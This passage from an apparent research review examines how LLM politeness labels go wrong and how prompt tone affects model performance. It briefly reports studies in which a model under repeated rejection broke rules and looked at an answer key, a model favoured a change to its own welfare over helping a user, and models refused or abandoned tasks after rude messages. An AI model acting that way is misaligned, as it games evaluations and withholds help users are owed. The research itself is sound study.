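Longer comments have more room for both "you" and insults, but the pattern held among comments of similar length and among those in which no rater had found anything wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had almost the same problem. When the researchers made seven models flag as many comments as the human majority did, each flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words at least three times as often as those with none.

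This doesn't yet show that the word itself is to blame. People say "you" when they argue with each other, and the models might be reacting to the argument. So the researchers changed the pronouns and left everything else alone. A fixed rule turned "you" into "they" or "them" and "your" into "their", and Haiku labelled the original and the edited version in the same batch. They also did the reverse with comments that contained "they" but not "you". All of the comments in this table were ones that fewer than 20% of raters had called toxic:

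| Edit | Haiku's flag rate for replies deeper in a thread | Haiku's flag rate for comments that start a thread |
|---|---|---|
| "You" to "they" | 28.4% → 19.5% | 22.7% → 19.9% |
| "They" to "you" | 9.8% → 14.6% | 17.0% → 22.1% |

The pronoun clearly affects the label in both directions. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they". Swapping pronouns mechanically can produce odd sentences, but the drop was nearly the same for the study's paraphrases, which were written to keep the same politeness. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of the paraphrases in the third person.

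The pronoun explains only part of the excess, though. Haiku's flag rate was 39 points higher for non-toxic comments with four or more of these words than for those with none. Rewriting such comments lowered the rate by 12 points, about a third of the gap. The rest presumably comes from things that go with addressing someone, such as disagreement. These extra flags can create a false trend in a study, and telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the trend worse.

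Users who report a chatbot's mistake to it naturally say "you", as in (d), "You keep missing the null case." If a politeness labeller has the same bias, it will count some ordinary bug reports as rude, and a model that makes more mistakes will seem to have ruder users.

Evidence also suggests that the bias is weaker in this setting. The researchers tested Haiku on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which contains conversations between people and chatbots, with each turn labeled safe or unsafe. Among the safe turns, Haiku flagged those with a "you" about as often as those without (0.2 points less), possibly because "you" is normal in a conversation between two parties. More than half of the safe turns contained it, compared with only 23% of non-toxic comments at the start of a news thread. But Haiku still flagged turns with three or more of these words more often than turns with none. A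 single "you" in (d) may therefore be harmless, but a long, patient explanation of what "you" did wrong and what "you" should do instead is still at risk of being flagged.

These results all concern toxicity, which is not the opposite of politeness. The raters of the news comments judged whether a comment was likely to drive people out of a discussion. A politely worded attack on an ethnic group might do that, while a curt request such as "Fix the bug." would not. A model that wrongly treats "you" as a sign of toxicity therefore won't necessarily treat it as a sign of rudeness.

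Politeness also differs from toxicity in how much pronouns can matter. Whether a harmless reading recommendation says "you" or "they" should not affect its toxicity, but it can affect its politeness. "You keep missing the null case" threatens the listener's face because it blames the listener, whereas "they keep missing the null case" blames somebody else. People seem to respond to this difference. In the Stanford data, requests with a sentence that opened with "you" scored 0.30 below average.

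A politeness labeller should therefore react to "you" to some extent, but it may react more than people do. Researchers could test this by having people and the model rate pairs such as "You missed the null case" and "The function misses the null case", then comparing how much the "you" version lowers each set of ratings. If it lowered people's ratings by 0.2 points and the model's by 0.6, the extra 0.4 would be bias. None of the studies described here has done this for messages to an assistant.

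### When the three measures disagree

When a message's human rating, model label and word-list score disagree, it is more useful to look for the cause than to go with the majority. Taking the majority works well if the three make independent mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is then right about 90% of the time. But if the same words lead the model and the word list to make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong whenever they are, even if the human rating is right, and its accuracy will be only 80%.

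Ordinary messages don't help much with this, since most rude messages contain rude words and nearly every method labels them correctly. Pita describes an experiment from another field, in which models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. They seemed to do well until researchers wrote pairs of sentences that shared most of their words although neither followed from the other. Accuracy fell below 10%, far worse than guessing, because the models had been relying on shared words. Three of the six example messages can test politeness labels in the same way.

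The Stanford cues make (c), "Great job, genius. You broke it again.", look polite, but most people would call it rude. If the model also labels it rude, the word list is almost certainly wrong. If the model labels it polite, its agreement with the word list is no reason to doubt the people, because both results are probably based on the literal meaning of "great job".

(d) "You keep missing the null case." is different because people disagree about it. Suppose three of five raters call it neutral and two call it rude, while the model labels it "rude" and the word list scores it −0.30. The list's score comes entirely from the opening "you", and the model may be reacting to the same word. Changing the message to "The code keeps missing the null case" would show whether it is. If the label stays "rude", the model is probably responding to the complaint or to "keep", as the minority of raters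 may have been.

A list of insults will flag (e), "Translate: 'You are an idiot.'", because of the quotation. If people and the model both label the message civil, the list is wrong. If the model also labels it rude, the analyst can replace "an idiot" with "a genius" and run it again. The user is equally polite to the assistant in both versions, so if the label changes, it reflects the quotation. If people disagree with each other about (e), the likely reason is that the instructions didn't say whether to rate the user's manners or all the text in the message.

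## When a model labels how it is itself treated

Any labeller that mistakes criticism for rudeness will mislabel some messages, but the mistake matters more when the labeller is also the model being studied, because the same misreading may change how the model responds. A study can then find that rudeness affects the model when it doesn't. This finding is circular because it comes partly from using one source for two purposes. Circularity can also arise when the labeller sees the model's reply, when the definition of "rude" shifts to fit the model's reactions, or when a related model checks the labels.

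### One reading behind both the label and the behaviour

Suppose users send a model 1,000 messages, each with a task, and the model labels every message as rude or not rude. In this invented example:

- Human raters consider 50 messages (5%) rude.
- 100 messages (10%) contain pointed criticism, such as "You keep missing the null case." Criticism is independent of rudeness, so 5 messages are both rude and critical.
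- The model completes 80% of tasks when the message contains no criticism and 60% when it does. Rudeness makes no difference.
- The model labels a message rude if it is rude, critical or both.

| Messages | Number | Model's label | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude only | 45 | Rude | 36 |
| Critical only | 95 | Rude | 57 |
| Rude and critical | 5 | Rude | 3 |
| Neither | 855 | Not rude | 684 |

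The model flags 45 + 95 + 5 = 145 messages, or 14.5%. It correctly labels the 50 rude messages and the 855 that are neither rude nor critical, so its accuracy is 905 out of 1,000, or 90.5%. Agreement by chance would be 0.145 × 0.05 + 0.855 × 0.95 = 0.8195, which gives κ = (0.905 − 0.8195) ÷ (1 − 0.8195) ≈ 0.47.

The model completes 39 of the 50 tasks in messages that humans label rude and 741 of the other 950, which is 78% in both cases. It completes 96 of the 145 tasks in messages that it labels rude itself (66.2%) and 684 of the other 855 (80%). Rudeness therefore seems to lower the model's success rate, by 13.8 points, only when we use the model's own labels.

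Accuracy and κ can't detect this problem. If the model's 95 false flags had been on random messages instead of critical ones, both figures would stay the same, but the false effect would disappear because the expected success rate would be 78% in both groups.

Some evidence supports both halves of the example. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), an automatic detector labelled Reddit posts about AI as toxic or non-toxic. It wrongly flagged 32 of the 654 posts that people considered non-toxic (4.9%), about half the rate in the example. Thirteen of the wrongly flagged posts criticised AI products or companies in strong language, and nine disagreed with the other side without insulting anyone.

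Criticism can also change what a model does. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected answers from Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The model became more likely to break rules, and the rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. The researchers call their results preliminary. Together, the two studies make the example plausible, but neither shows that one misreading causes both the label and the behaviour.

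### A label that depends on the reply

A labeller that sees the whole exchange may judge the user by what the assistant said next. Suppose the assistant answers "You keep missing the null case" with "I'm so sorry, I understand your frustration." The apology gives the labeller a reason to think the user was angry, although the user's message would be the same if the assistant had just fixed the code. Similarly, a refusal could make a civil request such as "Please write an insulting letter to my neighbour" look hostile.

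If the labeller sees the assistant's replies, its labels can create a false link between rudeness and apologies. Suppose 100 users send borderline complaints and the assistant apologises to a random half of them. The labeller calls a complaint rude 40% of the time when it sees an apology and 20% of the time when it doesn't, so it labels 20 + 10 = 30 complaints rude. Of these, 20 (67%) received an apology, compared with 30 of the other 70 (43%). An analyst would wrongly conclude that the assistant apologises more often to rude users.

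The labels for Claude.ai conversations are open to this problem because Shao and colleagues let the labeller see the replies. Their data also link each label to the others, including whether the conversation contained friction (49.7% did), so someone could test whether rude users run into more friction. But any correlation might arise partly because the same apology or refusal led the model to assign both labels.

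### A definition that follows the model's reactions

An analyst can also end up using "rude" to mean whatever the model reacts to. Suppose a team tries ten versions of its labelling prompt and keeps the one whose "rude" label best predicts refusals. Even if none of the ten labels is related to refusals, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant link at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the labels are independent. The team would then report that rude users get more refusals, even though it chose its definition of rudeness because it predicted refusals.

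The circularity is more obvious if a study defines rude messages as those that make a model end the conversation, and then reports that models leave rude conversations. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel et al., 2025) gives a similar example from search engines. If the top ten results of BM25, an old keyword-based method, defined which documents were relevant, BM25 would get a perfect score.

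The choice of test messages can have the same effect. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) studied 11 kinds of harm to a model, chosen from the situations that earlier research had found most aversive to models. The list includes insults, but also tedious tasks. This suits a study of how models represent harm, but nobody could use the list to show that models dislike mistreatment, because the items were chosen for being aversive to models.

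### A check by the same model or a relative

Suppose the analyst in the 1,000-message example asks a second model from the same company to check the labels. If it also treats criticism as rude, the two models flag the same 145 messages and κ between them is 1. Only 50 of those messages are rude, a precision of 34.5%. The models agree because they make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct.

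In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 called 22% of news comments toxic and its Claude Sonnet 5.5 called 27% of a smaller sample toxic, while the human majority flagged 7.6%. An analyst who compared only the two models' figures could be misled into thinking that about a quarter of the comments were toxic.

### Why counts are less exposed

A count of rude messages doesn't relate the label to the model's behaviour, so a misreading that affects both can't make the count circular. It can still make the count wrong, and in the example it raises the share of messages labelled rude from 5% to 14.5%. This is an ordinary labelling error that a comparison with human ratings would reveal.

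The other three problems do affect counts. If one assistant apologises more than another, a labeller that sees the replies may find more rudeness among the first assistant's users, even when the users' messages are identical. If the definition shifts, the percentage measures something different. A check by a related model may leave errors in the 14.5% uncorrected.

Comparing counts is especially risky when each model labels the messages sent to it, because one model's labels might give 14.5% and another's 5% for the same messages.

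### When the model's own label is the right measure

All of this assumes that human raters decide what counts as rude, and they may be the wrong people to ask if the question is how a message registers with the model. A psychologist who wants to know whether a participant felt insulted asks the participant, not a panel of strangers. By the same reasoning, if a model treats criticism and insults alike, that is a finding about the model rather than a labelling error. Alavi and colleagues relied on a similar argument when they used GPT-4-Turbo to label the prompts it would later answer.

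This is a good defence, but it supports only a narrow kind of claim. In the 1,000-message example, the analyst could write:

"The model's success rate was 13.8 points lower on messages that it labelled rude with this prompt."

That statement is true and useful to anyone who wants to predict when the model will fail. The analyst couldn't write "Rudeness lowers the model's success rate by 13.8 points" or "Rude users get worse help", because both are false in the example. Even the true statement needs a note that the label "rude" includes criticism, since most readers will assume the word has its usual meaning.

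The comparison with a participant also has a weak point. Participants report on something that happened to them, but a labelling model usually receives the message in a separate session, as text to classify, and hasn't tried to fix the bug or been told that it failed. Its label is more like someone's answer when asked how they would feel if they received the message. The label may still predict how the model reacts when it is the addressee, but this needs to be tested.

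Jhaveri and colleagues study *functional welfare*, their term for behaviour that resembles a person's when things are going well or badly, and that varies with how well the model represents itself as doing. They propose testing whether several measures of such a state agree, and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. A "rude" label would pass similar tests if it accompanied a change in the model's internal activity and predicted the model's performance on a later, unrelated task. Without such evidence, the label describes how the model classifies messages and may have little to do with how they affect it.

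### How far to trust a model's reports

Research on models' self-reports and internal activity shows how strong the defence is. None of the studies below tested politeness labels or established that a model feels anything.

A self-report is most useful when it changes with the situation and not with irrelevant wording. Szeider (2026) tested whether self-reports meet this standard in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, using GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt and made a new demand each time. With every action, the model had to rate its state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

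The models could also use a second tool, described as clearing their "strain" and returning them to a neutral state. It had no effect on the task, but ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points right after a model used it. A tool with a neutral description produced smaller drops, and none for Claude Opus 4.5. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's response more neutral, the drop was 1.29 points, so the description seems to account for most of the effect. None of the 200 runs succeeded, so progress on the task does not explain the drop.

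Timing may explain part of the drop, because models were told in the tool's description to use it when they noticed strain, and unusually high ratings tend to fall back anyway. Szeider also notes that the reports might accurately reflect an internal state that the wording had changed. Similarly, people who take a placebo often report less pain, and their reports may be sincere. Either way, the ratings were a poor indicator of how the task was going.

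Politeness labels might be steadier because the model has a specific message to judge, but the surrounding text could still affect the labels. To test this, researchers could have the model label "Fix the bug." twice, once after an introduction that describes its users as hostile and once after a neutral one.

Anthropic found a similar sensitivity to framing in tests published in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It asked several models to choose between giving a user minor help and a change meant to improve the model's own welfare. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the welfare change 47% of the time when the question was neutral, 80% when it came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and 90% with a note that training might make models undervalue their own welfare.

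But the answers were fairly consistent when Anthropic only reworded the question or reordered the options. Every model disagreed with its own most common answer less than 24% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview only 8% of the time. A model's report can therefore stay consistent when the question is reworded and still depend heavily on who seems to be asking. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview probably lacks reliable access to its own internal states.

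#### Insults aimed at the model

Researchers can also look at a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Tagliabue and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes sentences about pain from sentences about fear, anger and other things people might confuse with pain, and found one in all 25 open models they tested. They measured how strongly it appeared in 420 short conversations, just before the next reply, and standardised the scores so that 0 is a model's average across the conversations.

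To test whether the pain pattern depended on the target of an insult, the researchers rewrote messages so that users insulted themselves instead of the model. For example, "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The pattern's average score fell from +0.58 to +0.12, and it was lower in 22 of the 25 models. The score for a similar pattern for negative emotion fell only from +0.79 to +0.68. The pain pattern therefore responds to the target of an insult as well as the words. A good measure of how users treat a model also needs to distinguish insults aimed at the model from insults users aim at themselves.

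But the pattern seems to represent harm to whoever speaks next, not specifically to the model. The researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant mistreated the user, and measured the pattern just before the user's reply. Harmful conversations scored +0.46, almost the same as the +0.45 with the usual roles.

It also doesn't rank messages by rudeness:

| Type of conversation | Average score |
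|---|---|
| Gaslighting | +0.85 |
| Repeated rejection of the model's work | +0.72 |
| Anger and insults | +0.64 |
| Passive aggression | +0.08 |
| Tedious tasks | +0.05 |
| Praise | −0.10 |

Repeated rejection scored higher than insults, although a user can reject an answer several times without being rude. Passive aggression is impolite, but it scored about the same as a boring task. If an analyst adjusted a "rude" label to match these scores, the label would measure the model's reactions rather than rudeness.

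There is also little evidence that the pattern affects how models normally respond to insults. When Tagliabue and colleagues removed it, 24 of the 25 models gave essentially the same replies to hostile conversations. They warn that this doesn't settle the question, because the models' replies had shown little distress to begin with.

#### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic's research found clearer effects on behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used stories in which a character felt a particular emotion to identify patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for 171 emotion words. They also asked Claude to choose between two activities at a time, and used its choices to rate the activities with the Elo system used in chess.

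Artificially strengthening the "hostile" pattern while Claude read about an activity lowered that activity's score by an average of 303 points. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win only about 15%. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern raised the score by 212 points.

These results support part of the defence, because they show that an emotion concept inside a model can change the model's choices. But Jhaveri and colleagues note in their review of this research that the states models enter naturally are weaker than those researchers induce. An ordinary rude message may have a much smaller effect.

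The patterns mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the text Claude was processing, not a lasting mood. Claude had one set of patterns for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's, and it used the same two sets for any two characters in a dialogue. It could therefore recognise that a user was angry, and label the message rude, without any matching reaction in its representation of the assistant.

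Sofroniew and colleagues say that their findings don't imply subjective experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly interprets the findings as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. This evidence makes a model's label of how it is treated worth studying, but it doesn't justify reading the label as a report of hurt feelings.

### Models that score their own output

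Another reason to distrust a model's judgment of its own treatment is that models may favour their own work. The effect can be very small. In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), three models judged how well a sentence kept its meaning after a model had translated it into another language and back. All the judges were also among the models whose translations they scored.

The researchers compared each judge's score with the average of the other two judges' scores for the same translation. Judges rated translations by their own exact model 0.035 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.056). This is less than 1% of the scale's range. They rated translations by any model from their own company 0.025 points higher, and most of that difference came from Google's judge.

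Dietz and colleagues report a much larger distortion in search systems. They used a language model to reorder the systems' search results and then had the same model score them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by the model's judgments, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human judgments. The reordering did improve the results according to people too, but the model's scores greatly exaggerated how good they were.

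Neither figure estimates bias in politeness labels. Users write most of the messages a chatbot receives, so the labeller is usually not labelling its own text. Self-preference could matter if the labeller also sees its own replies, since it might treat a user's criticism of them as unfair. It could also matter if users paste in text the model wrote, or if researchers use the model to write polite and rude versions of a prompt, as Alavi and colleagues did.

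The search example is closer to the politeness problem, because one model's judgment affected both the results and their score. In a politeness study, a model's reading of a message can affect both its label and its response. But the reordering put the results the model rated highly at the top, which guaranteed a high score. A chatbot doesn't choose its answers to match its politeness labels, so the distortion is likely to be smaller.

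### What the remedies fix

An analyst who has to work with existing conversations can use four remedies. An experiment that sets the tone of each message in advance avoids some of these problems.

| Remedy | One reading behind label and behaviour | Label depends on reply | Definition follows reactions | Related model checks labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the reply | No help | Solves it | No help | No help |
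| Label before the outcome exists | No help | Solves it | Helps if the definition is fixed too | No help |
| Use another model family | Helps | No help | Helps a little | Helps |
| Use people | Helps most | Solves it if they can't see the reply | Helps if the definition is fixed too | Solves it |

Analysts should nearly always hide the reply from the labeller, because it takes little effort. If the labeller also sees earlier replies as context, those can contain apologies and refusals too, so the user's first message is the safest one to label.

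More context doesn't always improve the labels. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Claude Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising as replies got deeper in a thread, but human labels showed no such rise. When Haiku was also shown the comment that each reply answered, the false rise grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level.

Labelling each message before the model answers it prevents the outcome from influencing the label. If the analyst also fixes the prompt then, nobody can later choose a definition for how well it predicts the outcome. The model should do the labelling in a separate session, because a model that has just written "rude" might answer differently. But these steps don't correct for a misreading that affects both the label and the behaviour. In the 1,000-message example, the false effect would still be 13.8 points.

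#### Why another model family helps only partly

Changing the example shows what another model can contribute. Suppose the subject model misreads only half of the critical messages as rude, and its success rate falls to 40% on that half but stays at 80% on the other half. Its average success rate on critical messages is still 60%.

The subject model flags all 50 rude messages and, on average, 47.5 of the 95 that are critical but not rude. It completes 39 of the tasks in the rude messages and 19 of those in the flagged critical messages, or 59.5% of the tasks in flagged messages overall. Its success rate on the remaining messages is 80%, so comparing flagged with unflagged messages gives a false effect of 20.5 points.

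Now suppose that a model from another family also misreads half of the critical messages, but a random half. The subject model's success rate on the misread messages is then 60%, the average for critical messages, so it completes 28.5 of the 47.5 tasks instead of 19. Its success rate is 69.2% for flagged messages and 78.9% for the rest, which reduces the false effect to 9.7 points, less than half its previous size. The effect doesn't disappear, because the new labeller still mistakes some criticism for rudeness.

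If the second model misreads exactly the same messages as the subject model, the false effect stays at 20.5 points. Shared training data therefore limits the remedy. Companies train their models on much of the same web text, and if "you" often appears in arguments there, models from different companies can all learn to treat it as a sign of hostility.

All seven models in *"You" Is Not Toxic* shared this bias to different degrees. When each model flagged as many comments as the human majority did, the two Claude models overstated the rise in toxicity by 0.39 and 0.49 points per level of reply depth. Four of the five open models overstated it by 0.18 to 0.26 points. Replacing Claude with one of those four would have roughly halved the error.

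Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, found even less benefit from changing models. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered survey questions and then rated its answers on a numerical scale. The variance of its errors was 0.21, compared with 0.87 for a method based on text similarity. When GPT-4o, a model from a different company, rated Claude's answers instead, the variance was nearly the same. Vera Pichardo concludes that the low variance is a general property of language models and doesn't come from rating their own text.

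A narrow spread of errors isn't necessarily a fault. In another test, Claude and GPT-4o gave the expected rating 87% and 83% of the time, compared with 65% to 67% for the similarity method. But the ratings were also biased in one direction, and such errors don't cancel out. So a politeness labeller from another company isn't automatically independent.

Dietz and colleagues suggest having several models vote and excluding any related to the system under evaluation. This won't help if most of the remaining models treat criticism as rude.

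#### Using people

Human raters are the best choice for judging whether messages are rude. They can make mistakes too, and some will also consider "You keep missing the null case" rude. But the quirks that affect a model's performance are less likely to affect human ratings.

People who only review the model's labels tend to accept them, so they provide much less protection. Dietz (2026) suggests in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people should decide what matters and the model should only look for it.

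For politeness, people could write two separate questions, one on whether the user insults or belittles the assistant and one on whether the user criticises its work. In the original 1,000-message example, the analyst could then leave out every message that contains criticism. The model would complete 80% of the tasks in both the remaining 45 rude messages and the other 855, so the false effect would disappear. This works only if the model can recognise criticism reliably, which the analyst would need to check against human labels.

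Human ratings can't show how a message registers with the model, so they don't replace the model's own label for studying that. They can still show what kinds of messages the model labels rude. In the example, they would show that 95 of the 145 messages it called rude were critical but not rude.

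## Experiments that set the tone instead of labelling it

An analyst who wants to know how rudeness affects a model doesn't have to label users' messages. The analyst can write a polite and a rude version of the same request, send both to the model and compare the results. The effect of tone is then an average over all the requests:

effect = average of (result for the rude version − result for the polite version)

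Every task appears in both tones, so the rude group can't contain harder tasks than the polite group.

This design avoids most sources of circularity. The subject model no longer labels the messages, so one misreading can't produce both the label and the behaviour. The analyst also sets the tone before the model replies, so the reply can't influence the tone. But a team that tries ten rude wordings and keeps the one with the largest effect again lets the model's reactions define rudeness. And if a related model writes or checks the versions of a message, its tendencies can still affect the result.

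Experiments can also produce false effects. Suppose half of the rude versions criticise the model's work and none of the polite ones do. The model in the 1,000-message example, whose success rate depended on criticism and not on rudeness, would then complete 70% of the tasks in the rude versions and 80% in the polite ones. Experimenters therefore have to show that people find the rude versions ruder, and that the versions don't differ in anything else that affects the success rate.

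### Wordings that people ranked

In an early experiment, reported in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. Two of the researchers drafted four levels, and two or three native speakers of each language helped extend them to eight. To check the wordings, the researchers then asked native speakers to rank all eight in a questionnaire.

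If everyone had agreed with the intended order, the average ranks would run from 8 for the politest wording to 1 for the rudest. The actual averages were:

| Language | Politest | Rudest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6.80 | 2.00 |
| Chinese | 7.16 | 1.07 |
| Japanese | 7.74 | 1.18 |

People also ranked the levels in between in the intended order in all three languages, which is good evidence that the rude wordings were ruder than the polite ones. The English figure of 2.00 is oddly high, because the rudest wording calls the model a "scum bag" and threatens it. Careless answers are a plausible explanation, since the two ends would have averaged 7 and 2 if one in seven people had ranked the list backwards by mistake.

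Ranks show the order of the wordings but not how rude each one is. The respondents ranked templates with blanks for the task, and the final prompts sometimes differed from those templates. For example, the English template for the second most polite level has two "please"s, but the version for exam questions has only one.

The researchers tested English prompts on 5,700 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. These are some of the scores:

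| Model | Politest | Second-rudest | Rudest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 57.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4 | 75.8% | 76.6% | 76.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.1% | 51.3% | 28.4% |

Llama's score fell by almost half at the last step, where the insult and the threat first appear. Llama sometimes refused to answer these prompts because of their language, and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. The same model without chat training scored 54.7% on the politest prompts and 51.2% on the rudest. Refusals probably explain much of Llama's drop, and it may have been just as able to answer the questions correctly.

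The best politeness level varied by language. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 scored highest with the second-rudest prompt and lowest with the rudest. In Chinese, it scored lowest with the rudest and most polite prompts.

The prompts differed in whether they discouraged giving reasons, as well as in tone. The politest English prompt told the model that it didn't need to give reasons, while the rudest threatened it if it gave any. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right option appeared anywhere in it. The polite prompt may have raised scores simply by allowing longer answers, which were more likely to mention the right option.

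### Wordings that annotators sorted

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) used far more wordings. Its collection, PLUM, has 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, in five categories: two kinds of politeness, two kinds of impoliteness, and bare commands. A language model drafted the prompts, and native or near-native speakers revised them.

The annotators agreed well on each prompt's category, with an average κ of 0.83. This is better evidence than most tone experiments have, although the annotators had revised the drafts to fit their categories, so new readers might agree less. Their agreement also doesn't show that the categories match the theory behind them. The example of positive politeness begins "Could you please help me understand", but Brown and Levinson would class "Could you" as negative politeness.

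The researchers sent the prompts to five models with no earlier conversation, after a polite one, or after an impolite one. Software scored the 22,500 responses on eight measures, including coherence and readability, and averaged the eight scores into a quality score between 0 and 1.

The paper's summary says that polite prompts improve quality by up to 11%, but this figure seems to come from the effect of the earlier conversation on one model, Llama 3. The category of the prompt made no significant difference in English or Hindi. The five models' English scores average 0.595 for positive politeness, 0.609 for prompts that belittle the model and 0.628 for bare commands. In Spanish, however, both kinds of impolite prompt scored significantly higher than positive politeness.

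In English, a polite earlier conversation raised the score by 0.030 compared with an impolite one, a significant effect. But one of the eight measures is how closely the response resembles the earlier conversation, and another compares the response with the prompt. A model could therefore give the same answer to a polite and a rude user and receive different scores. To rule this out, the scoring would have to exclude the user's wording.

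### Wordings that nobody rated

The best-known result in favour of rudeness rests on much thinner evidence. In October 2025, Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar of Pennsylvania State University published the first of two papers called *Mind Your Tone*. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature wrote 50 multiple-choice questions and their answers. Each question then appeared in five tones, four of them set by an opening phrase and the neutral one with no opening phrase. The second *Mind Your Tone*, from May 2026, includes a February 2026 rerun. GPT-4o's average accuracy over ten runs was:

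| Tone | 2025 paper | 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

Dobariya and Kumar don't say who or what wrote the opening phrases, and they report no ratings of them. "You poor creature" is clearly ruder than "Would you be so kind", but the finer distinctions are less certain. They classify "If you're not completely clueless, answer this" as rude and "Hey gofer, figure this out" as very rude, but raters might well reverse the two. Every prompt also contained the instruction "Please answer this multiple-choice question", so even the very rude ones were partly polite.

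The original four-point gap is a difference of two questions out of 50. The significance tests compared the ten runs, so they show that the gap recurs with these questions, but not that it would appear with others. In the rerun, the gap shrank to 0.4 points. Two other models scored above 97% in every tone, which left little room for differences between tones.

Larger tests don't show a general benefit from rudeness. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 1,446 questions, using one very polite and one very rude phrase from the earlier 2025 paper. The models usually scored slightly lower with very rude prompts. But only four of the 54 comparisons for individual subjects were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 2.7.

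In the second *Mind Your Tone* paper, Dobariya and Kumar also used 570 MMLU questions and added threats and flattery. GPT-4o scored 81.0% with very polite prompts and 81.2% with very rude ones. GPT-5-nano fell from 82.4% with neutral prompts to 71.2% with threats, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with threats. Tone can affect some models' scores, but these results don't support a general rule about politeness.

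Guey and colleagues studied much harsher language. They used 448 scripted conversations in English and Chinese, each with five user messages about a harmless task. In 384 of them, the user moved from a neutral request to frustration, insults and finally sustained abuse. In the other 64, the user stayed at frustration.

After the last abusive message, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to continue and offered no way to resume in 24 of 48 replies, the highest rate among the eight models. Four of the models never did this. One of those four was Claude Fable 5. All 48 of its replies included a statement that it was still available, but only seven contained any visible work on the task.

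The three model judges came from companies whose assistants weren't in the test, and they weren't told which assistant had written a reply. Human coders checked many of the labels. The judges' labels matched the coders' well for complete withdrawal (F1 of 0.836) and less well for milder withdrawal (F1 of 0.644 to 0.675).

These checks concern only the replies. The researchers report no ratings of how abusive the user's messages were, so only their script defines the steps from insult to personal abuse. This matters little when comparing a neutral request with sustained abuse, since few people would dispute that difference. The judges weren't shown the model's name, but they saw the user's message with each reply. This could make them more inclined to read a short reply as a withdrawal when it followed an insult.

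It is also unclear what made the models walk away. They did so in none of their replies to the first three messages, four of the 384 replies to the fourth and 62 of the 384 to the fifth. By then the language was harsher, but the user had also been hostile for longer. The models rarely walked away from conversations that stayed at frustration, but those conversations differed from the others in several other ways too, and Guey and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of severity.

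### What changes besides politeness

Even a short insult changes several things at once. The table compares three opening phrases from the first *Mind Your Tone* paper:

| | "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" | "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" | "I know you are not smart, but try this." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tone | Very polite | Very rude | Very rude |
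| Words | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Imperatives | None | None | "Try" |
| Uses of "you" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claim about competence | None | Doubts that the model can solve it | Says that the model isn't smart |
| Literal request | A solution | Yes or no | An attempt |

A difference in accuracy between the first two couldn't be due to length, but it could be due to the extra "you", the doubt about competence or the change of request. The doubt about competence can't be removed without removing the insult, because it is what makes these phrases rude. Researchers can instead test whether it matters by adding rude phrases that don't mention ability, such as "Hurry up, I haven't got all day."

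Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate tone by keeping all their opening phrases between 18 and 25 words. They measured the length of the answers, which affects the cost of using a model. GPT-4o's answers averaged 277 tokens after the polite phrase and 223 after the rude one. But the rude phrase included an instruction not to "give any extra text", and a polite request for a short answer might have had the same effect.

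Kumar and Dobariya labelled the tones themselves and checked them with VADER, a word list that scores sentiment from −1 to +1. The rude phrase scored −0.09 and the very rude one −0.10, although the very rude one includes the question "Are you completely stupid?" They say the scores aren't a full validation of politeness, and the near-identical scores for these two phrases support that.

Researchers who have a language model write the versions can't assume that it will change only the tone, even if they tell it to. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), researchers told a model to change the style of advice but keep its position and depth. The median length rose from 51 to 116 words, and much of the advice changed its position. Requests to a chatbot might be easier to rewrite than advice.

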